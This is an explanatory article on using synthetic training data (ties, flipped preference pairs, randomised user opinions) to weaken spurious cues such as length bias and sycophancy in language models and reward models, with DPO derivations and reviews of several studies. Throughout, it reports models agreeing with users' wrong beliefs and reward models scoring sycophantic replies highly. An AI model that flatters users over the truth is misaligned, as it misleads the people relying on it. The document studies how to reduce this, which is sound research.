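# Synthetic Training Data Against Spurious Cues in Language Models and Reward Models

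## How surface cues get into fine-tuned models and reward models

A large language model is first trained to continue text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through fine-tuning, or post-training, on examples of good answers and judgements about which of two answers is better. A well-documented weakness of this further training is that the model can pick up features that merely accompany good answers. If the preferred answers in a dataset tend to be long, or tend to side with the person asking, the model may pad its answers and agree with users even where this doesn't help. One remedy is to create synthetic training examples in which the feature no longer accompanies the better answer.

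### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The developer collects prompts, each with a good response, and trains the model to make each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of that response more probable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this stage as largely teaching format and the basic ability to follow instructions. The training objective treats the parts that make a response right the same as the incidental parts, so the model learns to reproduce both.

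The next step uses preference pairs. Each pair has two responses to one prompt, and a person or a language model marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. According to Lambert, preference training mostly shapes style and other tastes that are hard to quantify, so models can easily pick up accidental stylistic patterns from it.

In the classic recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the pairs to train a reward model. It takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, links these numbers to choices:

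$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning; a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so anything the responses share cancels out. Any feature that regularly differs between chosen and rejected responses helps predict the choice, whether that feature is accuracy or word count.

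The language model, now called the policy, then writes responses, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of those that score well. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved, and a larger $\beta$ holds it closer.

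Best-of-n selection uses the same reward model without changing the policy. The system draws $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, treat $n$ as a way to vary optimisation pressure. A larger $n$ selects responses with higher reward scores, including those the reward model overrates.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), train the policy on the preference pairs themselves. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, starts from the fact that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution: the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for $r$ expresses the reward through the policy, plus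 a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, and the loss for one pair becomes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

A quirk in the pairs therefore reaches the policy directly, with no separate reward model in between for developers to test and repair.

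### What counts as a spurious cue

A spurious cue is a surface feature that predicts the right or preferred answer in the training data but does not make it right or better, whereas a core feature, such as factual correctness, does. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) bases this distinction on the assumption that people's preference should not change when the surface feature changes and the substance stays the same, which also serves as a test for spurious cues.

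A model shows sycophancy when it shifts its answer towards a user's stated opinion, such as "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney", even though the opinion doesn't change the correct answer. A reward model has a length bias if it scores one of two explanations with identical content higher because it repeats itself for an extra paragraph. A model has a position bias if it changes its answer to a multiple-choice question when the correct option moves from C to A, since the question is still the same.

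These cues get into the data largely because each of them is sometimes informative. Users are often right, and longer answers often do contain more information.

### How cues enter the data

A reward model can learn a surface cue because raters like it, as when they choose a response because it flatters the user. It can also learn the cue when raters have no such bias. Suppose that users state true beliefs in 80% of conversations and that raters reward only accuracy. Good responses will then agree with the user about 80% of the time, so a reward model can predict many of the raters' choices by scoring agreement, without checking any facts.

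Optimisation can then enlarge the error. Shapira and colleagues show that under light optimisation pressure, agreement with users' false beliefs rises when agreeing responses earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. The size of the rise also depends on the starting model, since one that almost always corrects the user produces few agreeing responses to reinforce. In their analysis, the optimiser amplifies a bias in the reward but does not create it, so they look for the source in the preference data.

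Researchers had suspected for some time that models learn sycophancy from their data. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) generated multiple-choice tests in which a user first states a view, for example on politics or philosophy. Larger models more often gave the answer the user preferred. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour on free-form tasks in all five assistants they tested. When a user suggested a wrong answer, even tentatively, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

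Sharma and colleagues then analyzed 15,000 response pairs from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. A logistic regression on these features predicted the human choice 71.3% of the time on unseen pairs, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

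Optimising against a reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2. Best-of-n selection with up to 32 samples reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured, although the same reward model did better when prompted to value truth. Some kinds increased during reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contribute. In a separate test on 266 common misconceptions, the reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, although on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. The researchers had picked the sycophantic replies from 4,096 samples for their persuasiveness,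 so these figures describe a hard case.

### Tracing sycophancy to preference data

The regression on HH-RLHF did not distinguish between agreeing with a user who is right, which is not a fault, and agreeing with one who is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) designed their study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, around this distinction. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets: HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers pick the more helpful response; Chatbot Arena, where visitors to an open website vote between two models; and Community Alignment, where annotators in five countries choose among four responses. A language-model grader judged whether each claim by the user was valid and rated each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. This produced 41,783 graded instances.

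The table shows the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable than the other response, equally agreeable, or less agreeable. The gap is the "more" share minus the "less" share. The last column shows the same gap for inappropriate agreement, which means failing to challenge a claim that needed correction or qualification.

| Dataset | More | Equal | Less | Gap (points) | Gap in inappropriate agreement (points) |
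|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

Raters tended to prefer agreeable responses, but much of this preference was for warranted agreement. For valid factual claims, the gap in favor of agreeable responses was +14.5 points in HH-RLHF and +14.2 in Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, it was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The preference seems to depend a good deal on who the raters are and what instructions they receive.

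These figures weaken the claim that people simply reward flattery, but they don't rule out a problem with the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to favor agreement in general. The study audits labels but trains no models on them, so we don't know whether a reward model trained on these pairs would favor agreement only with valid claims or with any claim. The measurements are also rough. Two grader models agreed on which response was more validating in only 54% to 61% of pairs, although all three graders tested found a positive gap in every dataset.

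Language models acting as judges can also introduce the cue. In a second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of the rubrics defined the value as validating the user's views. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning against each rubric and against a counterpart that played the value down. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% with the value emphasised and 36.93% with it suppressed. The difference is modest, and the team had selected these values because they were likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions.

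### Whether the training method makes a difference

Developers could leave the data alone if they had a training method that ignored spurious cues. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared SFT, DPO and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from single responses marked good or bad). They planted artificial patterns in nine training sets covering arithmetic, questions about a document and instruction-following. Each set had two versions, one with the pattern in 10% of the examples and one with it in 90%. They trained three sizes of Llama model on each version with each method, which produced 162 models.

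No training method was best on every task. Accuracy fell most on document questions where the planted pattern was that the good response is always "no answer". When the pattern's prevalence rose from 10% to 90%, average accuracy fell from 0.465 to 0.108 with SFT, from 0.307 to 0.200 with KTO, and from 0.309 to 0.284 with DPO. In arithmetic, where correct solutions contained certain irrelevant words, accuracy hardly changed, going from 0.551 to 0.567 with SFT and from 0.775 to 0.781 with DPO.

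The flat results are less reassuring than they look. A model can insert a needless word and still get the sum right, so measuring accuracy would not detect the habit. On two of the three instruction-following tasks, most models scored too close to zero for the results to reveal much, and the comparison includes no training set without the pattern. Still, the results give developers no reason to expect that switching between SFT and DPO will get rid of an unwanted cue.

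### What makes a synthetic example targeted

That leaves the data. A synthetic example is targeted when its maker first names a cue and then sets the cue and the label independently of each other. Take the user's opinion. The maker writes a thousand arithmetic claims, half of them true, and tosses a coin to decide whether the imaginary user believes each one. The correct verdict follows from the arithmetic alone. A model that always sides with the user gets about half of them right, the same as guessing, so agreement earns it nothing. In symbols, the maker arranges that

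$$P(\text{label} \mid \text{cue}) = P(\text{label})$$

For preference pairs, the equivalent is that the response with the cue wins half the time among pairs that differ in the cue. To reach this balance, dataset makers can add flipped pairs, in which the response with the cue is rejected, such as a padded answer that loses to a concise one. They can also add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in the cue, and train the model to favour neither. Moya and colleagues study such ties.

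Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove a misleading correlation. If the longer response wins in 70% of 10,000 pairs, it will win in about 70% of 100,000 pairs from the same source, and the reward model will estimate the correlation more precisely. Moya and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model. Reweighting existing data, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend, can help, but only if the data already contains enough of the rare cases in which the cue doesn't indicate the better answer, whereas developers using synthetic data can generate as many of those cases as they need.

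Someone has to identify a cue before synthetic data can be designed to remove it. Making the correct answer independent of the user's opinion, for example, doesn't stop a model from relying on length. If every synthetic example comes from one template, the model may also learn to rely on the template's wording.

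## Why added examples weaken a cue, and when they overshoot

Ties and flipped pairs both weaken the link between a cue and the preferred response. Ties shrink the model's reliance on the cue towards zero but not past it. Flipped pairs train the model directly against the cue, so a developer needs far fewer of them, but a few too many make the model disfavor the cue. This difference follows from an analysis of DPO by Moya and colleagues, who simplify the policy enough to calculate the weight it gives a cue after training.

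### How much weight a cue receives

The analysis describes each response by a list of numbers, divided into core features $\phi_c$ and spurious features $\phi_s$. The policy is log-linear, which means that it scores a response by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto e^{\theta^\top \phi(x,y)}$$

Training changes the weights $\theta$ but not the features. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the change in the weights since the start of DPO, and let $\Delta\phi$ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The DPO loss for one pair then reduces to $-\log\sigma(\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi)$, which is the logistic regression loss on $\Delta\phi$.

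Averaged over the data, the gradient of this loss is

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\sigma(\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi))\,\Delta\phi\big]$$

The factor $1-\sigma(\cdot)$ is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong response. At the start it is one half for every pair, so the first step moves the weights along $\mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi]$, the average difference between chosen and rejected responses. If chosen responses are longer on average, the first step increases the weight on length.

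Whether it keeps that weight depends on where training settles. While the scores stay small, $1-\sigma(z)$ is close to $\tfrac12 - \tfrac z4$, with an error below 0.02 for $|z| \le 1$. Putting this into the gradient and setting it to zero gives

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top]$$

The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are the average squared differences in each feature. The off-diagonal entries record how far two features differ together, for example whether the more accurate response also tends to be the longer one. With one core feature and one cue, the cue's weight is

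$$\tilde\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}$$

The cue can gain weight in two ways. The $\mu_s$ term is the mean bias, which arises because chosen responses have more of the cue on average. The $\Sigma_{cs}$ term, which Moya and colleagues call correlation leakage, arises because the cue and the core feature vary together. Leakage can give the cue nonzero weight even when the cue is equally common in chosen and rejected responses.

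A small example makes this concrete. Let $\beta = 1$, let the average differences be 0.10 for the core feature and 0.06 for the cue, and let

$$\Sigma = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The solution has a core weight of 0.076 and a cue weight of 0.059. Mean bias adds 0.176 to the cue weight, and leakage subtracts 0.118 from it, although the term "leakage" suggests an addition.

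The minus sign subtracts the part of the cue difference between chosen and rejected responses that comes from the cue's correlation with the core feature. That part averages $\Sigma_{cs}\mu_c/\Sigma_{cc} = 0.04$. If the average difference were exactly 0.04, the cue weight would be zero, but it is 0.06, and the remaining 0.02 gives the cue its weight.

Such an excess can arise because raters like the cue itself, or because the model captures the core feature poorly and uses the cue as a substitute. Moya and colleagues prove that once a cue has a mean bias or varies together with the core feature, its weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning that it is zero only for exceptional combinations of values that make the two terms cancel exactly. Real preference data is unlikely to meet that condition. In one exception that matters in practice, raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula and judge by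 core features alone, and the model has full access to the same features. The two terms then cancel and training adds no weight to the cue, so the theorem doesn't show that careful raters always produce a biased model.

These equations don't include the number of pairs, so adding more data from the same source doesn't remove the cue weight. Moya and colleagues split the error after deployment into an estimation part, which shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ pairs, and a part due to the change in conditions, which doesn't shrink with more pairs. The second part does harm only if the cue's relation to quality changes. For example, a model that relies on length works tolerably well as long as longer answers remain better.

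### What ties and flipped pairs change

To turn a tie into training data, a developer flips a coin to decide which of the two equally good responses to mark as chosen, then uses the pair in DPO like any other. The random labels still have an effect because of the shape of the loss. Suppose the model scores the response with the cue 2 points higher. The loss is 0.13 if that response is marked as chosen and 2.13 if the other one is, which averages 1.13. With equal scores, the loss is 0.69 either way. The average loss is lowest when the scores are equal, so training on ties moves the cue weight towards zero and stops changing it once it gets there.

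In the linearised equation, ties add nothing to $\mu$, because the two labels cancel in the average. They do add to $\Sigma_{ss}$, the cue's own entry in $\Sigma$, because squared differences can't cancel. In the example, if the original data have a total weight of 1 and we add ties with a cue difference of ±1 and a total weight of 3, or three ties for every original pair, $\Sigma_{ss}$ rises from 1 to 4. The cue weight falls from 0.059 to 0.011, and the core weight rises from 0.076 to 0.096, close to the 0.10 it would have if the data contained no cue. Because the cue difference is squared, ties with a difference of ±2 would have the same effect with a total weight of only 0.75.

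Now add flipped pairs instead, in which the rejected response has one unit more of the cue and the two are otherwise equal. Their difference is $(0, -1)$, so they change $\mu$ as well as $\Sigma$. If $w$ is the total weight of the added pairs, the cue weight becomes

$$\text{ties: } \frac{0.08}{1.36 + 2w} \qquad\qquad \text{flipped pairs: } \frac{0.08 - 4w}{1.36 + 2w}$$

Adding ties moves the result toward zero but never past it. Flipped pairs bring it to zero at $w = 0.02$, or one flipped pair for every 50 original pairs. At $w = 0.1$ they overcorrect, giving a result of −0.21, which is more than three times the original size and in the opposite direction.

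The next table also gives the average lead, which is how much higher the policy scores the better response than the worse one. The last column is for the case where the cue's average difference changes sign and everything else stays the same.

| Training data | Core weight | Cue weight | Average lead, original pairs | Average lead, cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 0.076 | 0.059 | 0.0112 | 0.0041 |
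| With ties, weight 3 | 0.096 | 0.011 | 0.0102 | 0.0089 |
| With flipped pairs, weight 0.02 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| With flipped pairs, weight 0.1 | 0.182 | −0.205 | 0.0059 | 0.0305 |

The overcorrected model has by far the largest lead when the cue is reversed, so a developer who tested only on reversed cues would pick it as the best of the four. The fault shows up on the original pairs, where the model's lead is about half what it was.

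Flipped pairs with a total weight of about 0.016 reduce the cue weight to 0.011, while ties need a weight of 3, roughly 185 times as much, to do the same. But the right quantity of flipped pairs depends on the excess of 0.02, which a developer can't determine from real data. Giving the chosen response a real advantage doesn't solve this. If each flipped pair also favours the better response by one unit of the core feature, the cue weight crosses zero at $w = 0.015$ and reaches −0.25 at $w = 0.1$.

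These numbers illustrate only the linearised equations. In a language model, training may change the features themselves, scores often leave the range where the approximation holds, and nobody can write down $\Sigma$. The example gives reason to expect that ties undershoot and flipped pairs can overshoot, but it does not support any particular ratio of added to original pairs.

For many cues at once, Moya and colleagues prove a bound on how far ties shrink the cue weights. Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs in the training set, and let $\lambda_0$ and $\sigma^2$ be the average squared cue difference in ordinary pairs and in ties. If these are the same for every cue, the overall size of the cue weights falls to at most

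$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

of what it was. When cue differences in ties have five times the variance of those in ordinary pairs, a training set with 10% ties brings the weights down to 64% or less, and one with 30% ties to 32% or less. The proof needs an extra stability condition, which rules out ties that shrink some cues while strengthening the forces behind others. In simulations with log-linear models, the measured reductions matched the formula.

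### Tests on neural networks and a hotel-choice task

The theory no longer applies exactly once a network learns its own features. To test whether the pattern still held, Moya and colleagues generated pairs with known quality and known cues, scrambled both through a fixed random network, and trained a small neural network to score the result. They then tested the trained network on pairs in which the cues pointed to the worse option. Without ties, accuracy was about 25% and stayed near that level as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the training set, accuracy rose to about 70% with enough data. But the network still relied on the cues. Its accuracy was about 45 percentage points higher when the cues agreed with quality than when they opposed it. Without ties, the gap was 70 points.

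The language-model experiment uses Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Each prompt describes a user's needs and two hotels, and the model must choose the hotel that suits the user better. The right answer depends on price, distance, star rating and amenities. The descriptions also include seven irrelevant details, such as building age, lobby size and number of employees. In the 5,000 ordinary training pairs, these details track quality almost perfectly, with a correlation strength of 0.99.

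To make what they called informative ties, the team paired hotels of nearly equal quality, gave one the most impressive irrelevant details and the other the least impressive, and assigned the label at random. For comparison, they made non-informative ties, in which the details still followed the small remaining difference in quality. Ties made up 30% of the training set in both cases. The team then ran three tests of 2,000 pairs each: one like the training data, one in which the irrelevant details were unrelated to quality, and one in which they pointed to the worse hotel.

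| Training data | Details track quality | Details unrelated to quality | Details reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Non-informative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| Informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Extra data alone doesn't explain why informative ties help. Non-informative ties add the same number of examples, but informative ties gain almost 10 points more on the reversed test. On the test with unrelated details, the two kinds differ by only one point.

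The model trained on informative ties does better with reversed details than with unrelated ones, probably because of how the tests were built. On the reversed test, the details are a fixed function of quality, so two hotels close in quality also have similar details, and a modest weight on the details rarely changes the answer. Unrelated details can differ widely between two hotels of similar quality, so the same weight can change the answer. If this is right, the drop from 92% to 83% reflects remaining reliance on the cues, and a high score on the reversed test doesn't mean that the reliance is gone.

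The first ties added helped most. In a separate series of runs with five random seeds, accuracy on the reversed test rose from 64.1% without ties to 86.4% when ties made up half the training set. Just over half of that gain came from the first 10%.

The result is clear, but it comes from a setting that suits the method well. The cues were template fields in the prompt, which the team could change at will, and the model answered by picking one of two options. Length and flattery, by contrast, are properties of the responses a model writes. Moya and colleagues list natural preference data and larger models as future work.

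### Choosing which ties to train on

A tie affects the policy only if the policy currently prefers one of its two responses. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, turn this observation into a way of picking the most useful ties from a large pool. If $d$ is the difference in cues between the two responses and $m$ is the score lead that the policy currently gives one of them, the gradient from the tie is

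$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right) d$$

It is zero when the lead is zero, and it levels off when the lead is large.

The more thorough of the two rankings orders ties by their estimated influence on the model's reliance on cues, defined as the average squared contribution of the cues to the score lead. A tie's influence is how much this reliance would fall if training gave the tie a little weight and the core weights readjusted. Some ties have negative influence, so adding them would increase the reliance. In log-linear models, the predicted effects of single ties had a relative error of 4.2% and the right sign in 99.8% of cases. For a language model, the calculation takes a lot of compute because it requires a gradient for every tie and an estimate of the curvature of the loss.

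The low-compute ranking sorts ties by $|m|$ and needs only a scoring run with the policy and the reference model. If the differences between ties follow a Gaussian distribution shaped like the cue differences in the original data, a larger lead predicts a larger reduction in reliance on the cue. Under that assumption, no other rule that uses only the leads does better on average, at least to first order.

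The savings were considerable. The team tested on reversed cues throughout:

- In log-linear models, 100 ties chosen by score lead matched about 300 random ones.
- On a version of the hotel task, 500 chosen ties gave 92.1% accuracy and 500 random ties gave 74.6%. It took only 300 chosen ties to beat 750 random ones.
- In a second language-model task, the team inserted emojis into pairs of safe and unsafe responses so that the safe response usually had more of them in training. Here 500 chosen ties gave 68.4% and 500 random ties gave 59.3%. Beating 750 random ties took 500 chosen ones.

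The ranking that takes less compute did about as well as the influence estimate on hotels and better on emojis. The advantage of either method necessarily shrank as the selection approached the whole pool.

These figures count only the ties used in the final training run. The procedure first requires a pool of ties and a complete DPO run without them. It then scores every tie in the pool and trains again from the original starting point. *Selective Tie Learning* therefore reduces the number of ties to train on but not the number to make, and for natural text, making them is the harder part.

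### Whether the cue can be changed alone

Everything so far assumes that a developer can change the cue without changing the rest of the response. This is easy for emojis and the size of a hotel lobby, but harder for length, because an extra paragraph usually adds content. It is harder still for agreement with the user, because changing "you're right" to "you're wrong" changes whether the answer is true. In such cases the developer may have to edit the prompt instead, or accept a rough match.

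Ties also reduce reliance only on features that differ between their two responses. Moya and colleagues suggest ties that vary in many ways at once, which can help with cues that nobody has named, because the mathematics holds whether or not the developer knows which difference is the cue. But a cue that doesn't differ within the ties can gain weight. Suppose two cues each have an average difference of 0.06 and a squared difference of 1, and an off-diagonal entry of 0.8 because they usually occur together. With $\beta = 1$ and no core feature, each gets a weight of 0.067. Ties that vary only the first cue, again with a total weight of 3, lower its weight to 0.007 and raise the other's to 0.114, because the second cue can predict much of what the first one did. This doesn't contradict the proof, which bounds a combined measure of all the cue weights, not each weight separately.

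Researchers ran into a related problem some years ago with counterfactually augmented data in text classification. To make this data, people edited a text as little as possible so that its correct label changed, for example turning a positive film review negative by replacing "brilliant" with "dull". Since the rest of the review stays the same, a classifier should learn that only the adjective matters. The data helped classifiers on unfamiliar texts in some studies but not in others.

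Joshi and He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offered an explanation based on a simplified mathematical example and two crowdsourced datasets. The editors changed reliable features, but only some of them, and training on their edits could keep a model from learning the rest. In the film example, a complaint about the plot is also good evidence of a negative review, but it looks irrelevant because it appears unchanged under both labels. Joshi and He also found that the edits could strengthen existing spurious correlations. If editors habitually insert "not" to reverse a statement, for instance, the word becomes a cue.

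Their data changes a core feature and keeps the cue constant, while ties do the opposite. Variety matters for both, because a narrow set of edits teaches a model about those edits and can mislead it about features the editors didn't consider.

### Whether the two responses are equally good

The responses in a tie don't need to be exactly equal in quality. Moya and colleagues tested ties whose core features differed slightly at random, with a variance of 0.1 compared with 5 for the cues, and the cue weights still fell about as predicted. In that test, however, the differences in quality were independent of the cue, so the response with more of the cue was as likely to be slightly worse as slightly better.

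Suppose the tied responses in the worked example, still with a total weight of 3, differ by half a unit in the core feature. If the difference is independent of the cue, the cue weight still falls to 0.016, although the core weight drops from 0.076 to 0.068. If the response with the cue is always better, the cue weight overshoots to −0.023, because training pushes the model to score the two equally and a negative cue weight offsets the real advantage. If that response is always worse, the cue weight falls only to 0.045. Ties are therefore safe from overcorrection only if errors in matching the responses are uncorrelated with the cue. Lengthened answers that add a little useful information would break this condition.

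Biased labels on the added near-ties can also strengthen the cue. A developer might ask a judge to pick the better response in each near-tie instead of choosing at random. If the judge favours the cue in just 55% of otherwise equal pairs, the cue weight in the example rises to 0.174, about three times its value before any correction. The large number of ties makes the method work when the labels are random, but it also amplifies even a small bias in them. Labelling each pair both ways, or at random, avoids the problem.

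### Whether the cue carries information

The analysis assumes that people's preferences don't depend on the cue, which makes its ideal weight zero. But length and users' opinions are sometimes informative, and the model may be unable to assess directly what they indicate, such as how complete an answer is.

In these cases, every reduction in the cue weight makes the fit to the original pairs a little worse, because the uncorrected weights are by construction the best fit to those pairs. The falling lead on original pairs in the worked example shows this. The reduction is worthwhile if the correlation is likely to break, but otherwise the model loses accuracy and gains nothing. Informative ties left accuracy on ordinary hotel pairs unchanged at 92%, but we can't tell from that task how much accuracy is usually lost, since each description already contained the price, distance, star rating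 and amenities that determined the right answer. A model that lacks such direct evidence could lose more accuracy when training removes the cue it uses instead.

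## Training data that separates a user's opinion from the right answer

A user's opinion is part of the prompt, so a developer can change it without changing the response, which makes it one of the easier cues to separate from the right answer. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) paired true and false claims with imaginary users who agreed or disagreed at random. After training on this data, Google's larger Flan-PaLM models stopped agreeing with users who endorsed obviously wrong sums. The effect on questions of opinion was smaller, and a later test suggests that models trained on such data may also ignore users who are right.

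### How the examples work

Wei and colleagues started with 17 public datasets containing about 1.7 million labelled examples in total. The labels show, for example, whether a film review is positive or negative, whether two questions mean the same thing, whether one sentence follows from another, or whether a tweet is ironic.

A program turns each example into either a true or a false claim, chosen at random. If the dataset labels "this movie is great" as positive sentiment, the true claim is that the sentence is positive sentiment, and the false claim is that it is not.

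It then generates a fictional user. The name comes from a list of 10,000, the age is between 30 and 90, and the user is always a professor at one of ten leading universities with a PhD in linguistics. The user agrees or disagrees with the claim at random. The prompt ends by asking the model whether it agrees, with the options "Agree" and "Disagree" in random order so that the letters A and B don't predict the right answer either.

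The target answer depends on the claim alone. For the film example, there are four possible combinations:

| Claim about "this movie is great" | User's opinion | Target answer | Is the user right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is positive sentiment (true) | Agrees | Agree | Yes |
| It is positive sentiment (true) | Disagrees | Agree | No |
| It is not positive sentiment (false) | Agrees | Disagree | No |
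| It is not positive sentiment (false) | Disagrees | Disagree | Yes |

Always contradicting the user does no better on this data than always agreeing, so training on it doesn't teach the model to be contrary. If every imaginary user were wrong, the model could learn to contradict users regardless of what they said.

But the recipe leaves another cue in place. True claims always have "is" before the label and false claims always have "is not", so a model could get every training example right by checking for "not", without evaluating the claim. Joshi and He found the same weakness in hand-edited data when editors repeatedly inserted "not" to reverse a statement.

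### Filtering and fine-tuning

Before training, the team removed claims that the model couldn't already judge. They drew 100,000 examples at random, deleted the user's biography and opinion, and asked each model about the claim alone. If a model answered wrongly, they dropped the example from that model's training set, so each model trained on a different selection.

Wei and colleagues filter the data because a model can learn that truth doesn't depend on the user's opinion only if it has some ability to tell true claims from false ones. If the claim is "foo + bar = baz", the model can't tell whether the target is right, and the examples show only that the correct answer sometimes matches the user's opinion and sometimes doesn't. They feared that a model trained on such claims would learn to answer at random whenever a user gave an opinion.

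The filter works only if the model answers correctly because it knows the answer. A model that guesses gets about half of the claims right, so about half pass the filter even though the model can't judge any of them. This was roughly true of the smallest model, Flan-PaLM-8B, which did little better than chance when shown the claims alone.

The team mixed the remaining examples with ordinary instruction-tuning data, in a ratio of five to one, so that the models wouldn't lose their earlier training. They then fine-tuned each model for 1,000 steps, compared with up to 60,000 in the original instruction tuning. The 1,000 steps took about 20 minutes on 64 of Google's TPU chips for the 8B model, and six hours on 512 chips for the 540B model.

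### Results on the Flan-PaLM models

The models date from the early 2020s, so the results are useful mainly as a record of what the method did. Wei and colleagues tested the method in two ways.

The questions come from Perez and colleagues' tests on politics, philosophy and natural language processing, and have no agreed correct answer. The measure is how often the model picks the user's answer.

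They also wrote 2,500 false sums, such as 18 + 29 = 42104234, by multiplying each correct sum by a random number between 100,000 and a million. The test has one version in which a professor of mathematics says he agrees with the false sum and another in which nobody gives an opinion. Before the new training, all the models except the smallest rejected the false sums nearly every time when there was no opinion. When the professor agreed, all of them tended to agree too.

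| Model | Fall in answers matching the user's opinion | False sums endorsed by the user, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM-8B | 8.8 points | Agreed with all of them |
| Flan-PaLM-62B | 4.7 points | Rejected nearly all |
| Flan-cont-PaLM-62B (longer pretraining) | 10.0 points | Rejected nearly all |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | Between 4.7 and 8.8 points | Rejected nearly all |

The synthetic examples contained no mathematics, so the results on sums show some transfer. The effect on opinion questions was modest. Instruction tuning had raised the 8B model's agreement with users by an average of 26.0 points, and the synthetic data reversed about a third of that. When the team removed the users' biographies from the opinion questions, the models showed no strong preference for the answers those users would have liked, either before or after training. Agreement therefore probably fell because the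 models responded less to the user, not because their default answers changed.

The 8B model's behaviour on sums is the oddest result. Wei and colleagues suspect that it was too small to judge the training claims, which would have made the filter useless. Another possible explanation is that the model learned to agree with any claim that lacks the word "not". The false training claims contain the word but the false sums don't, so such a model would agree with every sum. This would also fit the 8B model doing so with or without the filter. One way to check would be to write false claims with a wrong label instead of a "not", such as "'this movie is great' is negative sentiment".

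Scores on two standard general benchmarks of exam questions and reasoning tasks hardly changed, with differences from −1.6 to +0.6 points. A further 1,000 steps of ordinary instruction tuning produced differences from −3.6 to +0.7 points, so the synthetic data did no visible harm.

### What the recipe depends on

Wei and colleagues varied the main ingredients one at a time, leaving out the 540B model to save compute.

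The filter mattered most for Flan-PaLM-62B, whose answers were erratic without it. With the filter, the model rejected nearly all the false sums that a user endorsed. The other 62B model also did best with the full filter.

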